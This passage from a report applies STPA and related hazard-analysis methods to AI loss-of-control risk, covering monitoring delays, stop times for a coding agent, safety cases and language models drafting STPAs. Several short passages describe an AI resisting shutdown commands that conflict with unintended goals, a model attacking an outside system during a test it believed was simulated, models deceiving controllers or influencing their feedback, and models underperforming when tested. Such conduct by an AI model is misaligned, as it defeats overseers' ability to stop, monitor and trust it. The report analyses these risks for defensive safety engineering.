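### Missing controllers and gradual drift

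The researchers paired STPA with two other methods. The first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), comes from Cody Fleming's 2015 MIT thesis. An analyst reads a document describing how people intend to run a system, then checks whether every control loop is complete, each safety responsibility is assigned to someone, and the controllers coordinate. AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one using safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation.

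The result has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships. The public sources do not identify the controller in four of these relationships, which cover maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessments and incident reports, so outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for them. Five relationships also lack feedback. In one, the company's senior safety officer can allow internal use of a model before a full audit, but the sources do not describe what information the officer receives.

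Another gap is that the sources describe several mechanisms that enforce limits on the agent, but not who writes those limits or keeps them up to date. Carlucci and colleagues also report that somebody can widen a model's use but nobody can narrow it. Their own table doesn't quite support this, because in it the senior safety officer can restrict deployment as well as authorise it. The gap they report seems to be limited to who can pull back a model that is already in use.

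With FRAM, one of the methods in the emergency braking comparison, the analyst instead looks at how safeguards could weaken while everyone does ordinary work. Carlucci and colleagues divided the work into six functions, including writing code with the agent, adding it to the company's systems, monitoring the agent and setting policy. They found four patterns:

- Several safeguards slacken together. People grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressures push them all in the same direction.
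- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard against which people judge its later work, so any bias in them becomes harder to see.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. This can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

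The first pattern matters because small declines in care multiply across safeguards. Suppose a harmful change has to get past an engineer, a reviewer and a monitor, and each misses it independently 1 time in 10. All three miss it 1 time in 1,000. If each becomes a little less careful and misses it 2 times in 10, all three miss it 8 times in 1,000. No single safeguard looks much worse, but the risk is eight times as high. If the three also share a blind spot, the risk is higher still.

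STECA and FRAM support each other here. STECA shows that nobody is named in the public record as responsible for keeping the policies current, and FRAM shows what could happen if nobody does. The researchers recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel. They had to adapt FRAM, which assumes that technology behaves much more consistently than people do. They also dropped two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was only ordinary software quality management.

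### False beliefs about the AI system

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) start from the simplest arrangement rather than a particular company. A person controls a process that contains an AI system, and the paper lists the ways control could fail in each part of this loop. Analysts can use the list as prompts when they write loss scenarios for their own systems.

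Some causes lie in how the controller decides. Regulators may not have set a constraint, or a company may relax one after a period without incidents that was only luck. A manager may know that a system should be switched off but refuse because the business depends on it. Other causes lie in the controller's process model. People may underestimate what an AI model can do and give it weak safeguards, or overestimate it and rely on it for work it cannot do.

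The stop command can also fail for a reason that a faster command would not fix. In one scenario, the AI system has goals that its designers did not intend, and obeys only commands that do not interfere with those goals. Barrett and colleagues trace this to the controller's process model, because the controller assumed that the system had the intended goals.

Barrett and colleagues tried out their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the list easy to use and many of its entries relevant, but did not test whether other analysts would find more with it than without it. They also left out managers, regulators, interacting AI agents and AI systems that act as controllers, so their boundary is much narrower than Dobbe's. Fillingham worked on both this study and the one with Carlucci, so the two studies' similar conclusions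 are not independent.

A false belief can affect more than one loop. Suppose a company tests how well a model can break into computer systems. The staff tell the model that it is in a simulation, but they have connected it to the internet by mistake. The model sees signs that its surroundings are real but continues its task and breaks into another company's system.

The unsafe control action is that the model attacks a system belonging to somebody outside the test. Its instructions give it a false process model, "this is a simulation". Unlike the bedroom heater, whose sensor gave no sign that anything was wrong, the model has such signs, but its belief does not change enough to stop it. In Thomas's scheme this is mainly unsafe controller behaviour, because adequate feedback is available.

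The people running the test are also controllers, and they too believe that the test environment is isolated. They get no feedback that alerts them to the connection in time. The two loops therefore need separate constraints. The staff must confirm that a test environment is isolated before and during a test. If what the model observes contradicts the description of its surroundings in its instructions, it must stop and ask. The first constraint matters more, because it does not rely on the model's judgement.

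### Intended practice and actual practice

A company's publications show how it intends to work. A controller missing from them may exist inside the company, and a safeguard they describe may not work. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this and present the missing controllers as gaps in the public record. They do not rank the hazards because they have no data on how often anything happens. Other analysts might also have drawn a different control structure from the same documents.

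The objection is most serious for FRAM, which analysts normally base on watching people work. From public documents, an analyst can infer that reviewers might become less careful as the amount of code grows, but not whether they have. To find out, the analyst would need figures such as the number of changes per reviewer, the time between an alert and a response, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries of these figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

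Access to insiders solves only part of the problem. Rismani could talk to developers, but the sepsis program was still running in the background and physicians were not acting on its alarms, while the insulin program was still at the research stage. None of these researchers followed a system in ordinary use long enough to see whether the hazards they predicted occurred.

### A model that works against its controllers

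STPA comes from the study of accidents, in which nobody intends the harm. Some AI safety researchers worry about models that would deliberately deceive the people who control them. Much of the method still applies to such models, because a hazardous command is hazardous whatever the reason for it. The team that analysed the XQ-58A already assumed that its neural networks could issue any command at any time.

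The difficulty arises when the analyst looks for causes and engineers fix them. A model working against its controllers might respond to better monitoring by looking for whichever weakness remained, whereas a slow decision procedure would not react. Fixing 34 of 35 causes could prevent most accidents, but might achieve much less against such a model. Feedback is also less reliable if the model can influence it, so several reassuring signals provide little assurance when they all depend on the model. H-3 and H-7 alert an analyst to this problem, but an analysis on paper cannot show that a safeguard would withstand a deliberate attempt to defeat it.

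FRAM has a similar limit, because it assumes people and systems are doing their best. All four patterns can occur without a hostile model, so they matter even to a company that trusts its agent. If that trust turned out to be misplaced, the patterns could also leave the company with weaker safeguards than it thinks it has.

Barrett and colleagues include deception among the causes they consider, and point out that analysts have already used STPA on organisations, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who may also deceive. But an AI system could differ greatly from a person in its speed and the scale of its deception. They leave open whether their approach would work for systems far more capable than today's, for which there can be no evidence yet. They suggest that if no control structure could keep such a system within its constraints, trying to draw one might at least show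 the designers that they should not build the system.

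## Turning the findings into tests, thresholds and deployment decisions

To act on an STPA, a company has to connect its findings to actions such as running a test or postponing a release. Engineers do this by extending the traceability links from the earlier steps. The full chain runs from a loss through a hazard, a safety constraint, an unsafe control action, a loss scenario, a requirement and a test to a decision.

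### The chain for a late stop

The study of a coding agent inside an AI company supplies the first four links in this example. The other four are illustrative.

| Link | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Loss | L-6: People lose control over the company's code or infrastructure. |
| Hazard | H-4: The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or independence [L-6]. |
| Safety constraint | SC-4a: The safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and independence at all times [H-4]. |
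| Unsafe control action | UCA-4.3a: The safety and security team stops the agent too late, after it has already produced dangerous or harmful output [H-4]. |
| Loss scenario | LS-1: Monitoring, the decision and the stop together take longer than the agent needs to do serious damage [UCA-4.3a]. |
| Requirement | REQ-1: The company must be able to stop the agent before it can do serious damage [LS-1]. |
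| Test | T-1: Testers time the agent on damaging tasks in an isolated copy of the company's systems, and time the whole stop in a drill [REQ-1]. |
| Decision | D-1: The company deploys the model only if the agent's fastest time exceeds the time needed to stop it by a set margin [T-1]. |

Following the links down from a loss shows what the company does to prevent it. If a hazard leads to no test, either nobody has checked the safeguard or a link is missing. Staff can also follow the links up from a test to see why the company runs it. For example, a manager who wants to save money by having people review alerts less often can trace T-1 upwards and see that later reviews would delay the stop and make L-6 more likely.

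The links are easier to maintain if engineers keep them with the software. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* stores each loss, hazard, unsafe control action and scenario as an object in Python code, so a team can record changes to the analysis as it does changes to the program. The chain can also start from a loss unrelated to physical safety. *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking whether an AI system meets ethical requirements, uses STPA with losses such as loss of fairness.

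Engineers can also trace requirements down from a specification. A complete trace shows that the company has addressed every requirement listed, but the list may be missing some. Suppose the company's specification requires that a person sees an alert within 35 minutes, decides what to do within 15 and can stop the agent within 2. Each limit has a test and each test passes, so the trace is complete. But the specification sets no limit on the total time, and checking the links between requirements and tests would not reveal the omission.

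An analyst using STPA asks what would happen if each command came too late, even if nobody has specified a time limit. The resulting chain can still be incomplete, because if a command is missing from the control structure, a reviewer has no links to check for it.

### Why 41 minutes is too long

Suppose that monitoring takes 30 minutes to bring a harmful action to somebody's attention, the decision takes 10 and the stop takes 1. All three are within the specified limits, but the total is

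30 + 10 + 1 = 41 minutes

If the agent can do serious damage in 20 minutes, the stop comes 21 minutes too late. This is another case of the implication gap, because every part meets its requirement but the system still violates its constraint. The specification would allow an even longer total of 52 minutes.

Only the 30-minute figure has a public source, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which gives it as the approximate time between the end of an interaction and a person's review of it. The starting point matters because some agents work for hours or a whole day without a break, and Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews a session after it has finished. If an agent does something harmful two hours into an eight-hour session, and monitoring starts only at the end, the stop comes 6 hours and 41 minutes after the harmful action. Some companies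 also use programs that immediately block actions they detect as risky, which avoids the delay for those actions.

The study's timing constraint needs rewording before anyone can test it. It requires the delay in detecting and stopping a problem to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", but a delay can't be compared with a velocity, which is a rate. A testable version would require the delay to be shorter than the time the agent needs to complete a damaging action.

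Let m, d and s be the times for monitoring, the decision and the stop, counted from the agent's first harmful action. Let T be the shortest time in which the agent can do serious damage. The stop prevents the damage only if

m + d + s < T

The company can use this condition to compare possible remedies:

- **A faster decision.** Even an instant decision would leave a total of 31 minutes.
- **Faster monitoring.** If nothing else changed, monitoring would have to take less than 9 minutes.
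- **A slower agent.** Running the agent at half speed would raise T to 40 minutes, which is still a minute too short.
- **An automatic stop.** If a program raised the alarm within 2 minutes and stopped the agent without waiting for a person, the total would be 3 minutes.

The automatic stop is the only one of these that would act with time to spare, but it would also stop agents that were doing nothing wrong. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported that over five months about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts needed further investigation, which is six or seven a day. If most alerts like these are harmless, a company that stopped an agent at each one would interrupt useful work several times a day. It could instead reserve the automatic stop for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending data outside the company.

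### What to measure and when to deploy

The company can measure how long a stop takes by holding unannounced drills, including at night. To measure T, testers could put the agent in an isolated copy of the company's systems and tell it to do something damaging, such as deleting backups. They would start timing at the first action that monitoring could detect.

The fastest run matters more than the average. Suppose the agent takes 20, 35, 50 and 75 minutes in four runs. The average is 45 minutes, which is longer than the 41 minutes needed to stop it, but the agent would finish two of the four runs before it could be stopped. Four runs are also too few. Even if 60 out of 60 runs took longer than a chosen time, up to about 5 per cent of future runs could be faster, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

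The threshold for T is therefore 41 minutes plus a margin. The margin has to allow for a slow night in the control room and for quicker methods that the testers did not find. It also has to allow for a model that performs worse when it detects a test. With an illustrative margin of 19 minutes, the threshold is an hour, and the decision rule could be:

- If the agent's fastest time is at least 60 minutes, the late stop is no reason to withhold the model.
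- If it is less than 60 minutes, the company must shorten the delays or restrict the agent and then repeat the tests. Otherwise it must not deploy the model.
- The company must repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the agent's tools or the monitoring.

The agent whose fastest time was 20 minutes fails. An older model that needed 90 minutes would pass with the same safeguards, so replacing it with the newer model would create hazard H-4 even if the monitoring stayed the same.

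The company also needs a rule for a mismatch it discovers after deployment. Under the second constraint for H-4, it must either improve the safeguards or limit the model to work the existing ones cover. If a loss has already occurred, the third constraint requires the company to halt the model, examine everything the model did while the safeguards were inadequate, and keep it off until tests show the safeguards are sufficient.

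Passing the 60-minute test deals with only one scenario. The same agent might still leak a password in two seconds, before anyone could react, so that scenario would need a different safeguard.

### Connecting STPA to company safety frameworks

AI companies already make conditional rules of this kind. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the companies commit to adding safeguards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, suggests using STPA to help decide which thresholds and safeguards a company needs. In a case study of an internal research agent that might leak a company's code, STPA identified technical, human and organisational causes that a published outline of a safety argument had not made explicit.

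Mylius describes how information could flow in both directions between STPA and a company's other safety work:

| Company process | What STPA can contribute | What the process can give STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Abilities that the safeguards assume the model lacks, which evaluators should test | Results that update the controllers' process models |
| Capability thresholds | Unsafe control actions and scenarios that depend on an ability, and so need a threshold | Contexts in which a command becomes unsafe |
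| Emergency procedures | Unsafe control actions that call for an emergency response | Commands to include in the control structure |
| Monitoring | Feedback that a controller needs but does not get | A source of feedback |

In the example, the evaluation measures T and the threshold is 60 minutes. The emergency procedure might let the person on duty stop the agent without asking a manager.

The link from evaluations back to process models is easy to neglect. Before the tests, the safety team may believe the new model needs 90 minutes to do serious damage, as the old one did. The evaluators then measure 20 minutes. If they report this only to the researchers who trained the model, the person on duty will still believe they have 90 minutes. The control structure therefore needs an arrow from the evaluators to everyone whose decisions depend on the result. Incident reports can also correct beliefs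 by showing that a suspected cause is real or that the analysts missed one.

Mylius presents these connections as possibilities and recommends working through an example of each. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Mylius proposes that a company test whether STPA is worth the effort by asking one or two people to analyse a single threat. People who already work in system safety would need a few weeks of training first. The company would record the hours spent and compare the findings with those of its current methods. The trial would be more informative if the analysts did not see the existing list of hazards until they had finished.

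Mylius found that frameworks published by OpenAI in 2024 and by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in 2025 mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. This finding may not hold for current frameworks, because OpenAI issued a new version in 2025 and Anthropic did so in February 2026. Carlucci and colleagues used both newer versions to work out who controls what at an AI company, but they do not report whether either names a hazard analysis method. A company might also use such a method without saying so publicly, which is why Mylius recommends that companies name their method.

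### Building a safety case on the chain

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Companies have often written one at the end of a project. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that engineers sometimes draw the argument's diagram to document decisions they have already made. An argument based on an early STPA can influence decisions while engineers are still making them.

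Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024), in *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*, use the links in an STPA to generate the first draft of a safety case automatically. The argument has six levels, and the claims at each level support the one above. For the coding agent, one branch might be:

| Level | General claim | Claim for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
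| 1 | The system has no unacceptable risk of a loss. | People keep control over the company's code and infrastructure. |
| 2 | The design deals with the hazards. | The safeguards match the model's capabilities. |
| 3 | The design deals with the ways each command could be unsafe. | The stop command works when the team needs it. |
| 4 | The controller does not carry out the unsafe control action. | The team does not stop the agent too late. |
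| 5 | The design prevents the loss scenario. | The stop takes less time than the agent needs to do serious damage. |
| 6 | The remedy is in place, and tests confirm that it works. | Drills and timed runs confirm the margin. |

Each level also includes explicit assumptions. One assumption at the first level is that the analysts have identified every relevant loss, and one at the third is that they have found every way a command could be unsafe. The engineers must name an activity that would justify each assumption, such as a review by a colleague, and then carry it out. Software can flag an assumption with no justification, a review that nobody has done, or an unsafe control action with no scenarios.

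Ahlbrecht and colleagues demonstrate this on a simplified system that warns pilots of a possible collision. In the part they show, the engineers had accepted a justification for 12 assumptions but carried out only 8 of the activities. In one loss scenario, which resembles the late stop, the warning comes too late because the designers assumed that pilots react faster than they do.

Such checks can find a missing link but not a false statement. For the coding agent, software could confirm that the late stop has a test, but not that 20 minutes is the agent's true minimum. Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that a generated argument may be wrong or insufficient, and that automation can give people false confidence in it.

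Mylius sketches a similar argument in eight steps and is more optimistic, suggesting that the pattern can build confidence that a safety case has missed no causes. But the pattern only organises the scenarios that analysts have already found, so any confidence that they have found them all has to come from how they searched. The pattern is more clearly useful for maintaining the safety case, because if an incident shows that an assumption is false, the company can follow the links to the claims it has to revise.

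### Choosing tests for machine-learning systems

The chain can also help testers decide whether to test a model alone or together with its users. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, describe how the research organisation MITRE used STPA to plan tests for the US Department of Defense. The tests are for language models that look up documents before they answer. Charnetzki and Pomales reduced the hazards to six general scenarios and matched each to tests at up to four levels: the model alone, a component such as the document search, the complete program (which they call the "capability"), and the program together with its users.

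| Scenario | Model | Component | Program | Program with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| A user puts the system to an unauthorised use | | | Yes | Yes |
| A harmless request produces unacceptable content | Yes | | Yes | |
| Poor-quality output goes unnoticed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A user cannot correct poor-quality output | | | | Yes |
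| A user relies on the system too much or too little | | | | Yes |

A team can test the last two scenarios only with users, so it would miss them if it relied on the model's benchmark scores. Similarly, testers can measure how quickly the coding agent does damage without involving the safety team, but they need the people on duty to measure how long it takes to stop it.

Charnetzki and Pomales kept the list short because long lists of hazards overwhelm the managers and users who have to set priorities. The drawback is that relying on a system too much and relying on it too little are opposite errors that need different tests. A tester could give users a mix of wrong and correct answers to see whether they accept the wrong ones or reject the correct ones. The presentation uses a fictional case and reports no test results, so it shows how to plan tests from an STPA but not whether those tests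 find more problems.

For conventional software, engineers can generate some of the tests automatically from STPA results. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) illustrates this with cruise control software running on a Lego robot. Generated tests are less conclusive for a learned component, because a neural network that behaves safely in two similar tests may behave unsafely in a situation between them.

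### Numbers that have to come from elsewhere

STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it can't rank scenarios by likelihood, and the chain for the coding agent does not show how often a late stop would happen. Ranking scenarios by the severity of the loss may put a very rare one ahead of a slightly less serious one that happens every week.

Other methods can supply some of the missing numbers. Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026) combined three methods in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems* to analyse a system that warns pilots of a stall and pushes the control column forward if they do not respond. They used functional hazard analysis to rate the severity of eight failure conditions, and fault trees to calculate the probability of the most serious ones. With STPA they found 31 unsafe control actions, nine of which the other methods had missed.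 They linked the unsafe control actions to the severity ratings and probabilities in one table.

These links need care because a fault tree can underestimate the probability of an unsafe control action that can also happen when every part works. The nine unsafe control actions that the other methods missed have no matching fault tree result. Chopart, Vidalie and De Bossoreille pass only the STPA scenarios that involve failures to a separate failure analysis. That analysis would cover a broken alarm but not the 41-minute delay, because the delay involves no failure.

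Thresholds also need measurements. One constraint listed by Nanda and colleagues requires the control surfaces to move within 50 milliseconds of a command. STPA can show that a late movement is dangerous, but engineers need to know how quickly the aircraft approaches a stall to decide whether 50 milliseconds is short enough. They must also include the time taken by the sensors and the computer, or they could repeat the mistake in the coding agent's specification.

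For the coding agent, even a careful measurement of T depends on what counts as serious damage. The agent might need only two minutes to delete one project's code but three hours to disable all the company's backups. It would fail the 60-minute test if deleting the code counts as serious damage and pass if only disabling the backups does, so the stakeholders should define serious damage when they agree on the losses, before anyone sees the results.

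## Checking whether an STPA was done well

A reviewer should check whether an STPA was done properly before anyone relies on the tests and thresholds that come from it. Since March 2025, reviewers have been able to compare the analysis with SAE International's J3307, the first STPA standard for all industries. SAE writes engineering standards for vehicles and aircraft.

### What SAE J3307 requires

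SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (J3307, 2025) defines the terms, the steps, the order of activities and the documents a team must produce. Vernacchia (2025), the chair of the task force that wrote it, explains in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that every sub-step has an objective, activities and required deliverables, which the team must document. The standard also covers support from managers, the choice of participants, the facilitator's role and an implementation plan. It sets out what a team must do, and a companion document, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), gives guidance on how to do it.

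Some governments and large companies now require STPA from their suppliers, and a contract can refer to J3307. A supplier that claims compliance is claiming that it carried out the required activities and can show the documents. This does not mean that it found the right hazards. Suppose an analyst draws the bedroom heater's control structure with the sensor in the bedroom, when it is in the hall. The analyst could complete every later document and still miss the danger of the shut door. SAE International says that teams can use the standard to demonstrate an "effective" STPA, but that claim is too strong unless somebody also compares the documents with the real system.

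The standard took five years to write. Vernacchia (2025), in *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307*, lists contributors from carmakers, aerospace companies, regulators and Google, among others. About 95 per cent of the task force were STPA practitioners, so they knew the work but were unlikely to question whether it is worth doing. The sponsoring SAE committee then voted on the draft. One member thought it should be a recommended practice rather than a standard. Vernacchia replied that the task force had modelled it on SAE's existing FMEA standard.

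### An audit of a government project

Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe how they used J3307 to find out why one project was going badly. A government had paid for several years of work applying STPA to an information system whose failure would have serious consequences. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the results disappointed the sponsor, who had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The auditors read the team's documents, interviewed the people involved and scored the project on 70 items:

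| Score | Meaning | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| – | Not applicable | 2 |

The project therefore earned 12 of a possible 204 points on the items that applied, or about 6 per cent. Thomas and Young found that the team had used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of the activities. They name three main causes: the project had no experienced facilitator, the team had no formal training in STPA, and nobody had written an implementation plan covering reviews, participation and quality assurance.

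The standard appeared after the work had begun, as Thomas and Young acknowledge, so the team could not have planned to meet it. Some of the zeros may be for documents that nobody had asked for at the time. But the handbook had included the four steps since 2018, and an analysis that skipped most of them would have been poor by the older rules too.

The audit gives better evidence of what was missing than of why the project failed. It covers one project, and other projects may have succeeded without a facilitator or a written plan. The auditors also have an interest in how the failure is explained, because Thomas helped to develop STPA and teaches it, and Young created a version of it for security.

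### Bad method or bad use

Thomas and Young say that without the standard, people might have concluded from the lack of progress that "STPA doesn't work". Their defence is reasonable for this project, because a method can't be blamed for steps that nobody took. But if its supporters explain every disappointing result this way, no result could count against STPA.

The comparison of STPA and FMEA by Sulaman and Beer shows how easily a defender of STPA could dismiss an unfavourable result by saying the analysis was done badly. Leveson and Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causes that older methods found. But Beer later found eight hazards with FMEA that Sulaman had not found with STPA. A defender could reply that this was not a proper STPA, because many of Sulaman's entries were failures of parts, which the handbook does not accept as hazards. However,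 the students in the Stuttgart study had only two hours of training, and their results favoured STPA. Anyone who discounts Sulaman and Beer's comparison for poor execution should apply the same test to the Stuttgart study.

To tell whether STPA failed or was badly used, reviewers have to judge how well an analysis was done before they know the outcome. They could score a set of finished analyses against J3307 without seeing the systems' service records. Other people would then check which analyses had anticipated the accidents and incidents that followed. If the high-scoring analyses had anticipated far more of these events than the low-scoring ones, bad use would be a good explanation for the misses. If they had done no better, either STPA would be at fault or J3307 would be a poor measure of how well an analysis was done.

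The FAA's evaluation, which Thomas and Van Houdt describe, withheld the service records from the analysts. If independent reviewers had also scored each analysis, a miss by a high-scoring team would have been evidence against the method.

Difficulty also counts against a method, even when the failures are the users' fault. Suppose STPA finds a certain flaw 80 per cent of the time when done well and 20 per cent when done badly. If half of all teams do it well, the overall rate is 50 per cent. An easier method that finds the flaw 60 per cent of the time for almost any team would do better. A company choosing a method therefore needs to know how often ordinary teams do it well, and J3307 gives researchers a way to measure that.

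### Faults a reviewer can see

Some faults are visible on the page, even to a reviewer who is not an expert on the system. Each of these examples uses the heater, the landing aircraft or the coding agent:

| Sign of the fault | Faulty entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard names a part. | The thermostat sticks. | Bedroom air rises above 30 °C. |
| An unsafe control action has no real context. | The operator does not give "force landing" when required. | The operator does not give "force landing" when the controller is about to abort, an abort would leave too little fuel, and the aircraft could land safely. |
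| A loss scenario only restates the entry. | The operator does not force a landing because they fail to act. | The operator expects a landing because the ground report was favourable and nothing warned of an abort. |
| A constraint has no owner. | Crosswind readings must be available. | The ground station must send the controller a crosswind reading before each approach. |
| The links stop short of a test. | The safety team must be able to stop the agent in time. | The same requirement, linked to a timed drill with a pass mark. |
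| "Not applicable" has no reason. | Applied too long: not applicable. | Not applicable, because "abort landing" has no duration. |
| No command leads to a hazard. | The hazard is unchecked code, but the diagram has no command for approving code. | The team adds "approve code change" and analyses it. |

The phrase "when required" is easy to overlook because it looks like a context. It is circular, like a hazard that contains the word "unsafe", because the purpose of the analysis is to find out when the command is required.

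Mistakes in the early steps usually take more work to fix, because a team that corrects a hazard has to search again for the commands that lead to it. A scenario that only restates the unsafe control action it should explain can often be rewritten without changing anything else.

A reviewer short of time can check a random sample of entries. If an analysis has 183 unsafe control actions and the reviewer finds no fault in 30 chosen at random, up to 15 of the 183 could still be faulty, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Sampling also can't reveal missing entries, so the reviewer still has to ask the people who run the system what the control structure leaves out.

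### Completeness and agreement between analysts

STPA's structure guarantees only that an analyst can cover everything in the diagram. If the diagram has five commands and each can be unsafe in four ways, the analyst has 20 cases to consider, and a reviewer can confirm that each has an entry or a reason for leaving it out. Thomas's formal scenarios allow a similar check in step 4. But the analyst must still use judgement to choose the losses, boundary, controllers and contexts. Carlucci and colleagues argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that such methods are meant to make these judgements open to inspection, not to remove them.

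For *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) had participants use STPA or one of two other systems-based methods on two occasions. The researchers measured how well each person's second analysis agreed with the first (reliability) and how well the results matched a reference standard (validity). Participants using STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly.

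This is a reason not to treat a single analysis as definitive. If one person's list changes from one attempt to the next, lists by different people probably differ at least as much, although the study did not measure that. A low match with a reference list is harder to interpret, because the analyst may have found a real risk that the reference list left out.

One remedy is to have several people analyse the system separately and combine their results. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested Net-HARMS, one of the other two methods in the study by Hulme and colleagues. Individual participants' analyses matched an expert analysis poorly, but pooling them improved the match significantly. Pooling may also help with STPA, but the study did not test this.

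Anyone who measures agreement also has to decide when two entries mean the same thing. One analyst might write "the controller aborts with too little fuel" and another "the flight computer breaks off the landing when fuel is low". Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ran into this problem when they compared STPAs drafted by different language models. Their first program compared the entries' labels and reported total disagreement even when the models had only used different names for the same controllers. A later version compared the words in each entry, but its match rate for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a program that compared meanings. A figure for agreement therefore means little unless the researchers explain how they matched the entries.

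Chopart (2026) reviewed 126 studies of STPA in aerospace and reports that many published analyses are incomplete and lack independent validation. Reported successes are therefore weaker evidence, because readers often can't tell whether the findings were correct or what the analysts missed. Chopart also found little work on how to filter the large number of scenarios that STPA produces. According to the review, teams that use model-based engineering, which keeps the design in a connected computer model, are well placed to carry STPA's results into later design and testing. Other teams tend to treat STPA as a separate exercise, which makes it more likely that its results are never linked to a test.

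### Language models as STPA analysts

STPA involves a lot of repetitive writing, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models, with poor early results. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a communications satellite. The first hazards it listed were failures of parts, such as a malfunction in the temperature control system. After 22 rounds of correction over two hours, it had produced two acceptable hazards. Thomas estimates that a person new to STPA needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this step and 10 to 20 minutes to do it. He used simple prompts, and newer models may do much better.

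Later studies found that models are more useful when people give them a narrower task. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, engineers supplied the losses, hazards and control structure for an aircraft's brakes, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rest. People familiar with STPA judged the results:

| Judgement | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
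| Correct and useful | 39 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Correct but useless | 6 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Incorrect | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The score for scenarios is much too high. The prompt included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to those instead of to the brakes' own hazards. In one, a satellite communication error causes a loss of scientific data, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes, yet the judges rated it correct and useful. In another, the structural failure of a wing causes a loss of structural integrity, which only restates the hazard. A reviewer using the checklist would reject both scenarios, as well as the unsafe control action that the brake control unit does not engage the automatic brakes "when required".

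GPT-4o was better at suggesting links between losses and hazards. In five examples from the handbook, it found every link that Leveson and Thomas had made. It also added others, which made up half of its suggestions in the example with the most errors. Some of the extra links were reasonable, such as the one between unnecessary exposure of a bystander to radiation and physical injury to a bystander. Because the handbook is public, GPT-4o may have seen the examples in training.

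Models can also extract losses, hazards and constraints from a document describing how people will use a system. In *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, Martins, da Silva and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this. About 80 per cent of the items it extracted were correct, and it found about 81 per cent of the items it should have. A second program detected incorrect sentences with about 89 per cent accuracy. These results are good enough for a first draft, but a reviewer would still have to find the roughly one-fifth of items the model missed. Most of the training examples were written by AI, so the model might do worse on real documents.

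Models did worse when they had to carry out a whole STPA on their own. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini this way. Both quickly produced a lot of text, but neither analysed the system as a whole or built on its earlier answers.

Tetteh and colleagues deal with some of these problems by letting ordinary software control the structure. Their program creates a place for every combination of command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each place with an entry or a reason why none applies. Other checks flag vague words such as "adequate", constraints that make no one responsible, and safety standards missing from a reference list. If a check finds an error, the program will not produce a PDF for distribution unless an engineer overrides the check and records why.

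This prevents a model from skipping a case, but the program creates cases only for commands in the control structure, which the model also drafts. The researchers tested five models on emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. These counts do not show which entries were correct or important, but a reviewer could reasonably ask what the shorter analyses left out.

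A person has to read the cases marked "not applicable", because the program can give that label to an incomplete answer. It did so for eight answers from DeepSeek-V3. The log records this, but someone who read only the finished table could mistake a software problem for a judgement that the command was safe.

Models can also make up citations and draw overconfident conclusions. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults like these. When they added 21 principles for good STPA to the model's instructions, the share of fully safe responses rose from 10 to 80 per cent. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. Specific rules are therefore worth writing, but a fifth of the responses still had some fault.

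### Which checks people should keep

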